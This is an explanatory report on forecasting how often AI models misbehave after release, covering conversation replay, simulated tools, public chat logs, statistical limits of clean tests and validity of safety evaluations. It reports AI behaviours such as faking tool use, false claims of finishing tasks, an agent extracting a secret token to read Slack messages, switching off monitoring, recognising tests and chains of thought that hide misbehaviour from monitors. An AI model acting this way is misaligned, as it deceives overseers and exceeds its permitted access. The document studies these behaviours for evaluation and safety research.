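| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method is best at predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The stress test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, and over the three releases their real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of these (92%) and the stress test in 7 (54%). Three of the stress test's six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict a direction. That is a serious weakness, but without extremism replay's lead is only two cases, with 9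 of 10 correct against the stress test's 7. Across all 20 behaviours, replay correctly predicted the direction of changes of at least 1.5-fold 84% of the time.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For the formal comparison, the team scored each forecast p against the real count by how surprising the count would be if p were true:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The p-values below are the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were really better. Williams and colleagues report three versions of the comparison:

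| Version | Replay better than assuming no change | Replay better than the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 behaviours (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, blind | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

After seeing the real rates, the team corrected two mistakes that had made the replay look better. It had made a programming error in the stress-test forecasts and had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Because these corrections came late, the team says the replay's final win over the stress test should not count as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones a decision-maker could have used, did not clearly beat either of the other methods.

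On average, the corrected replay forecasts scored slightly worse than assuming no change. Common behaviours dominate this average, so a poor forecast for something as rare as extremism barely affects it. The forecasts did much better than assuming no change on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These two results nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

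Williams and colleagues observe that replay beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the error of assuming no change equals the size of the change, which is at least 1.5 times for the first group and smaller for the second. Developers also don't know before release which behaviours will change, so they need to know how often a large *predicted* change comes true. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rates, the GPT-5.4 forecasts imply a change of at least 1.5 times for eight behaviours, and five of those moved in the predicted direction.

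Over all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. It is this high partly because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

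### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model does a sum with its web-browsing tool while behaving as if it had searched for something. It was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 in the study. The team's later audit of GPT-5.1's replayed conversations detected it, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the team knows of no other new misalignment in these releases that could have tested the audit.

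The same behaviour produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. In 200,000 replies, that is about 3 cases instead of about 70.

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently or because the replay environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own real conversations. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

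r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The factor that compares two replays shows the effect of the change in conversations, since the model and the environment are the same in both. The factor that compares a replay with real use shows the effect of the environment. The two effects can cancel out, so a forecast can be right by luck if changed use halves it and a flaw in the environment doubles it.

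Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error for calculator hacking. The team suspects this was mainly because it used different software from the kind that serves real users, and it has since changed the software.

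This is good news for the method, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how people will behave. But the 2.5 figure comes from one pair of similar models, with prefixes from December and January and real use from March. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about a release that changes what the product can do.

The age of the prefixes also matters. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this variation. The team sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

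### Later use in system cards

In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI still called the method experimental. It suspected, for example, that removing personal details from conversations was causing the grader to wrongly report that the model had fabricated facts.

For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI changed the comparison by having both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, reply to the same kind of GPT-5.5 prefixes, then comparing the two replays. If the replay environment halves the rate of a behaviour in both models, the ratio between them stays correct. A flaw that affects only one model would still distort the ratio.

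OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and false claims to have finished a task to fall by about 30%. OpenAI highlighted changes that would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for the number of behaviours it tested. About one in ten behaviours that hadn't changed could therefore be highlighted as changed.

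The environment seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 replied to its own prefixes, the median difference from its real rates was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the differences for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking from GPT-5.6 Sol. The older environment was bad at reproducing this behaviour in models that have it, so the result is reassuring only if the new environment does reproduce it.

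OpenAI did not carry out the last of the five steps for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay software too much to compare the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card fairly with the real rates. In April, OpenAI estimated that graders would flag about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies for harassment. In July, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the sixfold drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement. Readers can compare two models within one card, but they can't compare rates from one card to the next.

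### Replaying the work of a coding agent

An agent's next step may depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. The developer can't simply give the new model access to live systems during a replay, because the model might delete data or leak secrets, which are the harms the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool might have given. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

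- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

The record of the original session also includes unexpected failures, such as a service that was briefly down. Such failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator whose tools always worked would make a model look better behaved than it is. A commenter on the forum version of the announcement by Williams and colleagues adds that tool errors also prompt reasoning by models about whether they are in a test.

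To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Rates of misbehaviour in the simulated sessions were also close to those in real ones when the same model produced both. But the 49.5% result shows only that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two continuations apart. In later system cards, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated session about 42% of the time.

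OpenAI used a tool simulator again in its tests for the GPT-6 Astra system card. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each continued the same 54,218 Codex tasks, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations at level 3 and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53% that is too large to be chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages.

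Astra may not be as much better as this suggests, for two reasons. First, it wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding every task in which either model showed such awareness made little difference, as Astra still had 57% fewer flags, but this wouldn't exclude tasks in which Astra recognised the test without writing so. Second, the monitor relied partly on the models' chains of thought, and the same card reports that Astra's contain less incriminating information than Sol's. Astra may therefore have fewer flags partly because the monitor failed to detect some of its misbehaviour. This should affect highly destructive actions less, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise those from the actions alone.

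Real use of GPT-5.6 Sol provides a rough check on the replay's forecast. The replay predicted that the model would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't access ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public log of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 WildChat prefixes, then comparing the rate of each behaviour with the model's real rate. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team replayed recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

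That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that even calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at about its real rate. But the margin of error was wide. The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, so an outsider who forecast 10 cases per 100,000 could not rule out 1 or 100.

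Forecasts from WildChat are worst for behaviour that involves tools and long tasks, which its short chats hardly contain. Two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for six such behaviours about 37 times as large as for the rest. That can't be the same measure of error as elsewhere in their post, because these six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, and the average error across all eight was only 3.6. Results for these six are also significantly worse on their other measure, which is based on how surprising the real counts were, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

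Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the chain of thought, it is hard for a grader to tell that a model had doubts and hid them.

A public log also makes it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also shows up in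 extreme situations, or because common faults, such as complying too readily, drive Petri's overall scores. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The order hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

An outsider can make a forecast this way but can't check it, since the real rates are private. It's also unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, because its conversations were with older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to compare public logs with their own traffic. Publishing the real rates would help outsiders even more. For GPT-5.4, reusing the previous model's rates gives a typical error of about 1.8, lower than WildChat's average error.

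### New requests, later turns and grading errors

A replay can contain only what people asked of the old model, but people ask new things of a new model, as many did when ChatGPT gained a new image generator. Suppose that 8% of requests after a release are of a kind missing from the prefixes, and that the model fails on 100 per 100,000 of those requests and 10 per 100,000 of the others. The forecast would be 10 failures per 100,000 requests, but the real rate would be 17.2. No improvement to the replay environment would correct this. The developer would have to guess the new kinds of request and write some examples, as in an ordinary test.

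Replaying a single reply also misses effects that build up over a conversation. Suppose a new model breaks a rule in 50% of replies that come right after a breach and in 1% of all other replies. If the old model never broke the rule, the replayed conversations contain no earlier breaches, so the forecast is 1%. In a long conversation with the new model, the real rate f settles where f = 0.01(1 − f) + 0.5f, which is about 2%.

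The breakdown of errors for GPT-5.4 suggests that such effects were modest. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations include its earlier replies, so any build-up would be part of the error from the change in conversations, which was at most about 2.5. Williams and colleagues also tried replaying several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. But replaying later turns requires a simulated user, and simulated users behave quite differently from real ones, so this result may reflect the limits of the simulation more than the unimportance of later turns.

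Grading errors are harder to notice because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate the team checks it against. If the grader misses half the harassment, it will miss half in the replay and half in real use. The forecast can then match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

False alarms distort comparisons between models too. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is 10 per 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one clean reply in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 20 per 100,000. If the next model shows the behaviour twice as often, the measured rate will rise to about 30, an increase of 50% instead of 100%.

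OpenAI has published checks of the monitor it used on GPT-5.5's coding sessions. The monitor assigned level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated level 3, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. When the team removed the description of the relevant misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases at level 3 or higher, though it still rated 95% of them at least level 2. The monitor is therefore much better at recognising familiar misbehaviour than at judging how serious a new kind is.

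To find out how much a grader misses in ordinary chats, people would have to read replies it passed. If it misses 10 cases per 100,000, they would read about 10,000 replies for each missed case they found.

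## What a clean result can show about rare harms

Some failures are so rare that a replay of any practical size would probably miss them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. But people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University. At that volume, a failure in one of every 10 million replies would occur about 250 times a day.

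Today's volume is probably higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and a year later OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

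### The rule of three

A test result is clean if the grader finds no failures. Suppose that each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting n replies without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

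| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 7,500 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A model that fails once in 3 million replies would pass a million trials about 72% of the time, with the same clean result as a model that never fails. At ChatGPT's traffic, it would fail more than 800 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 7.5 billion clean trials, equal to three days of all ChatGPT's traffic.

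### When the limit holds

The trials have to be independent. Many safety tests contain families of similar prompts, and a model that handles one prompt in a family safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.57%. This correction is only approximate, but ignoring the correlation always makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

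Repeated replies to one prompt cause the same difficulty. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a test with 328 prompts and five replies to each. Four prompts produced at least one reply more harmful than a refusal, and for one of them about half the replies were. The 1,640 replies were therefore not independent trials. Because the card counts prompts rather than replies, readers can't calculate the share of harmful replies, which is what matters to users.

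The grader also has to catch the failures. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it can't recognise a kind of failure at all, a clean result sets no limit on that kind. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004%. They set theirs at 0.00286%, almost seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit would need at least ten examples to detect a new behaviour and that there might be up to ten new behaviours. Even this limit holds only if the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times.

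Finally, the test items have to be drawn from the same distribution as real requests. Suppose 10% of real requests are about medicines, and the model fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. A 1,000-item test with no questions about medicines will find no failures, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but the real rate is 1%. Adding a million more items of the same kinds would lower the limit to 0.0003% without changing the real rate.

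A clean test can still give an upper limit on the failure rate in use if it has the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions. Let W be the largest weight that reweighting gives any category. Under the usual assumption of reweighting, the failure rate in use is at most W times the rate in the test, so the limit becomes 3W/n. In the earlier four-category example, W is 2.5, so 1,000 clean items give a limit of 0.75%. If the test omits a category that occurs in use, W is infinite. The safety prompts that Kaur compared with ordinary chats were so different from those chats that a clean result on the prompts gives no usable limit for ordinary use.

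### How far a clean result should change a belief

An evaluator often wants to know whether a model is acceptably safe, and may already have some evidence. In an analysis from July 2026, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much a clean result should add to it. The calculation compares a risky model, which fails at rate p_u, with an acceptable one, which fails at the lower rate p_s. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the risky one by:

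Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A value of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a value near 0 means that it is strong evidence for the acceptable model. Suppose that the test is AdvBench, with its 520 prompts, and that the risky model fails on 0.1% of them and the acceptable model on 0.05%. Then:

Λ = (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

An evaluator who thought the risky and acceptable models equally likely before the test should now give the risky one a probability of 0.77/1.77, or about 44%. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates, with the acceptable model always failing half as often as the risky one.

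| Failure rate of the risky model | Its chance of passing all 520 prompts | Probability of the risky model after a clean result, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 50% | 460,514 |

A modest-sized test therefore gives good evidence about common harms. At a rate of 1%, 520 clean prompts should leave an evaluator fairly confident that the model is the safer of the two, but at 0.01% or below, the same result should barely change the evaluator's confidence. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is also far too few for harms that rare.

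This weakness arises partly because the two models' failure rates differ only by a factor of two, but a larger difference helps less than one might expect. If the alternative to a model with a 0.1% failure rate were one that never fails, there would still be a 37% probability after 520 clean prompts that the tested model is the risky one.

Kaur also finds that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favor the safer model, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that a clean test outweighs an observed failure. At 0.1%, a single failure favors the risky model, raising that model's probability from 50% to 61%, a bigger change than a clean result makes in the other direction.

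A test becomes much more informative if it is better at provoking failures in unsafe models. Suppose that a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 0.1%. But if the team succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, Λ is only 0.67. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To find the real ones, a developer would have to try the attack on models known to be unsafe and others known to be acceptable. The result would apply to determined attackers and would not show how often ordinary users encounter the harm.

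### Oversampling risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could use stratified sampling, which means including more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that a filter marks 1% of past conversations as risky, and that the new model fails on one in 1,000 of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one failure on average, and would contain none 37% of the time.

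If the developer instead replays 50,000 conversations from each group, about 50 of the risky ones will produce failures. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives:

0.01 × (50 / 50,000) + 0.99 × (0 / 50,000) = 0.00001

That is the correct rate of one in 100,000, with a margin of error of about 28% either way on the risky group's contribution. This is a usable measurement, whereas the same number of replays would otherwise probably have produced only one or two failures.

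The gain from oversampling depends on how many of the dangerous conversations the filter catches. The 50,000 ordinary conversations had no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 per 100,000 on their failure rate. Since they make up 99% of use, they could add up to 5.9 failures per 100,000 to the overall rate, nearly six times the estimate. A clean random sample of 100,000 would have given a limit of 3 per 100,000. Oversampling therefore gives a lower overall limit only if the developer has a separate reason to think the filter catches nearly all the dangerous conversations. A filter based on earlier models' failures may miss those of a new model.

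A model that nearly always refuses a request may still comply once in several thousand attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

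To avoid making so many attempts, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to create a less safe version. They sampled replies from that version and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the altered version writes a harmful reply 10% of the time and the original writes one once in 10,000 attempts. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 attempts, the original would probably write no harmful replies, but the altered version would write about 50, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

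This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary attempts per request, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

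A precise estimate of how often one request produces harm may be a poor guide to the same request in different words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of a harmful reply rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. Much of the risk in real use may therefore come from a few prompts that no test included.

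### Extrapolating from the highest-risk prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous those few prompts will be. The researchers, from Anthropic, the Canadian institute Mila and the University of California, Berkeley, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They can use this probability to detect danger even if every reply in the test was harmless.

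Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers found that the highest values tend to follow a straight line:

−ln(−ln p_n) ≈ a ln n + b

The forecast comes from fitting a and b to the ten highest-risk prompts in the test and extending the line to larger n. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the top prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top prompt in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000.

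To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried.

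The average error across settings was a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. The method usually erred on the side of caution. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any reply that contained a key piece of the instructions. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would produce such a reply in more than half of attempts.

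The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a day of ChatGPT messages would extend it by more than six. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of prompt, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues made accurate forecasts of a similar kind with their own estimates, but they randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test and the simulated use. Their result therefore doesn't show that the forecasts work for new requests.

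### When a new ability brings new requests

Suppose a new model can make payments, which its predecessor could not. One message in 10,000 asks for a payment, and the model sends one in every 1,000 of those payments to the wrong person. That is one failure per 10 million messages, or 250 a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume.

Past conversations contain no payment requests, so there are none to oversample. The ten highest-risk prompts from past use don't involve payments either, so a line through them can't predict payment mistakes. Both methods could produce a low forecast with a narrow margin of error and miss the problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that stratified sampling would not be enough in such a case. Use can also broaden without a new ability. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month.

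Jones and colleagues suggest small trials with real users and continued forecasting after release. A trial with 100,000 messages would include about ten payment requests, enough to reveal the new use but almost certainly too few to reveal the failure. The developer could then write and test 3,000 varied payment requests. If all were clean, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one failure per 1,000 payment requests. Because payments make up one message in 10,000, the upper limit across all messages would be one payment failure in 10 million. A random sample of all messages would need 30 million clean trials to give the same limit. The smaller test is valid only if the written requests resemble those that people will send and payments stay at one message in 10,000.

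## Judging evidence offered for a release decision

A random sample of ordinary conversations is good evidence about how often a model insults people, but almost worthless for judging whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Anyone weighing the evidence for a release therefore has to start with the claim the evidence is meant to support.

### Four kinds of claim

To show that a model has a dangerous ability, testers need only one success, and the test can be as artificial as they like. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer in a laboratory has that ability even if no customer ever asks for it. Kaur calculates that a success can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose testers produce a dangerous output with a procedure that would wrongly report such an output 5% of the time. Their finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/0.05, or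 20. If the ability rarely shows itself, failing to find it barely changes the odds.

Testers who want to show that a model lacks an ability have to give it at least the tools, time and expert help that a capable attacker would, but the test doesn't need to resemble ordinary use. The gap between testing and real use weakens this evidence when someone later has an advantage the testers lacked, such as better software around the model.

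Other claims concern what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. A tendency may appear only in particular circumstances, so the test has to resemble them. Those circumstances may be rare and need not involve an attacker. For example, a model might get a chance to switch off its own monitoring once in a million tasks. Test recognition weakens the evidence for these claims most, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being watched.

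Only a claim about how often a harm will occur needs evidence that resembles ordinary use in every respect, including the proportions of different kinds of use. Every part of the gap weakens such a claim: the wrong mix of questions, missing user history, models detecting that they are being tested, and changes in use after release.

Claims that safeguards withstand attack need evidence from tests that resemble hostile use. Past attacks are only a starting point, since attackers look for whatever the developer has not yet blocked. The usual measure, the attack success rate, also depends heavily on the rules of the test. If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of working, a tester who counts individual attempts will report about 2%, while one who tries each request 50 times and counts it as jailbroken if any attempt works will report about 64%.

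Running the same attacks on two models doesn't show which has better safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a study of such comparisons, concludes that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, a weak model may seem to resist an encoded request only because it can't decode it.

### From a score to a claim

A central idea in measurement theory, from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper on psychological tests, is that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. The same score can therefore support one conclusion but not another.

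Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this idea to AI. They distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract. The share of replies that a given grader flags as harassment is a criterion, while trustworthiness is a construct. The evidence that a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond the measurement. Applied to a release, their scheme gives:

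| Measurement | Claim | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment rate in a sample of last month's chats | Harassment rate in next month's chats | The sample covers the relevant cases (content validity), and the result carries over to the new month (external validity) |
| Failure rate on a stress test | Failure rate in real use | Scores on the stress test predict rates in use (criterion validity) |
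| Failure rate on a stress test | The model is "safe" | The score captures all of what "safe" means and nothing else (construct validity) |

Content and external validity matter in every row. Criterion validity is easier to establish than construct validity, because a developer can compare its earlier scores with what happened after release. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 when it checked its replay and stress-test forecasts against the rates observed after release. A developer could not check in the same way that a model is "safe" until someone had defined the word precisely enough to measure it.

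Salaudeen and colleagues also defend imperfect tests. A benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions may be poor evidence of general reasoning but still good evidence of the ability to answer such questions. When a test result only weakly supports a claim, it is often sensible to narrow the claim to what the result does support.

Many benchmarks come with no such argument. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 17.1% chose at least some of their questions by random sampling, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

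Taking questions from a convenient source can distort a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions use numbers that suit people working without calculators. A model's score on these questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

The 17.1% probably understates the problem for forecasting real use, since a benchmark can draw its questions at random from exam papers rather than from real use. But the review may have missed tests that companies developed without formal peer review, so its percentages don't describe the contents of system cards. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same article averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

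Training for a test can also change what its scores mean. Fodor points out that coaching raises people's scores on IQ tests but makes those scores less predictive of how they do on other tasks. A developer that trains a model to do well on a safety test should expect the model's scores to become less predictive too, and should check the result on tasks the model was not trained on.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the Salaudeen framework to 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers rated each study and settled disagreements by majority vote. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the evidence, which points towards the risk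 but has serious flaws, rather than the probability of the risk.

None of the 19 studies had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve it when testing for the most dangerous properties. For instance, a fully realistic test of whether a model would escape would have to give it a real chance to escape. Weak evidence of this kind is therefore not a reason to think the danger is small.

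Their results also show how much the framework depends on its users' judgement. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The evidence was also old, since it came from systems available by mid-2025. GPT-5.2 later succeeded in telling tests from real use, which is direct evidence of one part of situational awareness.

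### Medicine and aviation

Medical researchers distinguish a treatment's efficacy, which is how well it works in a controlled trial, from its effectiveness in ordinary care, where patients miss doses and have other illnesses. A benchmark score is closer to efficacy. Kaur also borrows the idea of surrogate endpoints from medicine. These are measures that stand in for the outcome that matters, as blood pressure does for strokes. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts that outcome in the patients who will receive the treatment, and a stress test needs the same kind of evidence before anyone treats it as a forecast. The comparison with medicine fails because a drug has a stated use, a dose and an outcome to measure, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer may change it from month to month. A trial can still answer a question about one use, as the experiment on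 medical decisions did, but nobody could run one for every use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers who report that AI caused an improvement to specify the AI assistance, the effect they estimated and the study period.

An aircraft manufacturer sets limits on weight, balance, speed and altitude, and has to show through tests, or calculations based on them, that the aircraft meets the safety requirements throughout that range. A general-purpose language model has no such range, because it accepts any text. Engineers can also estimate how an aircraft will handle between the conditions they tested, since a small change in weight usually has a small effect on handling. Developers can't assume that a small change in wording will have a small effect on a model's response, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful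 requests. Instruments warn pilots when they approach a limit, but a chatbot's users can't reliably tell when they have left the conditions in which the developer tested it.

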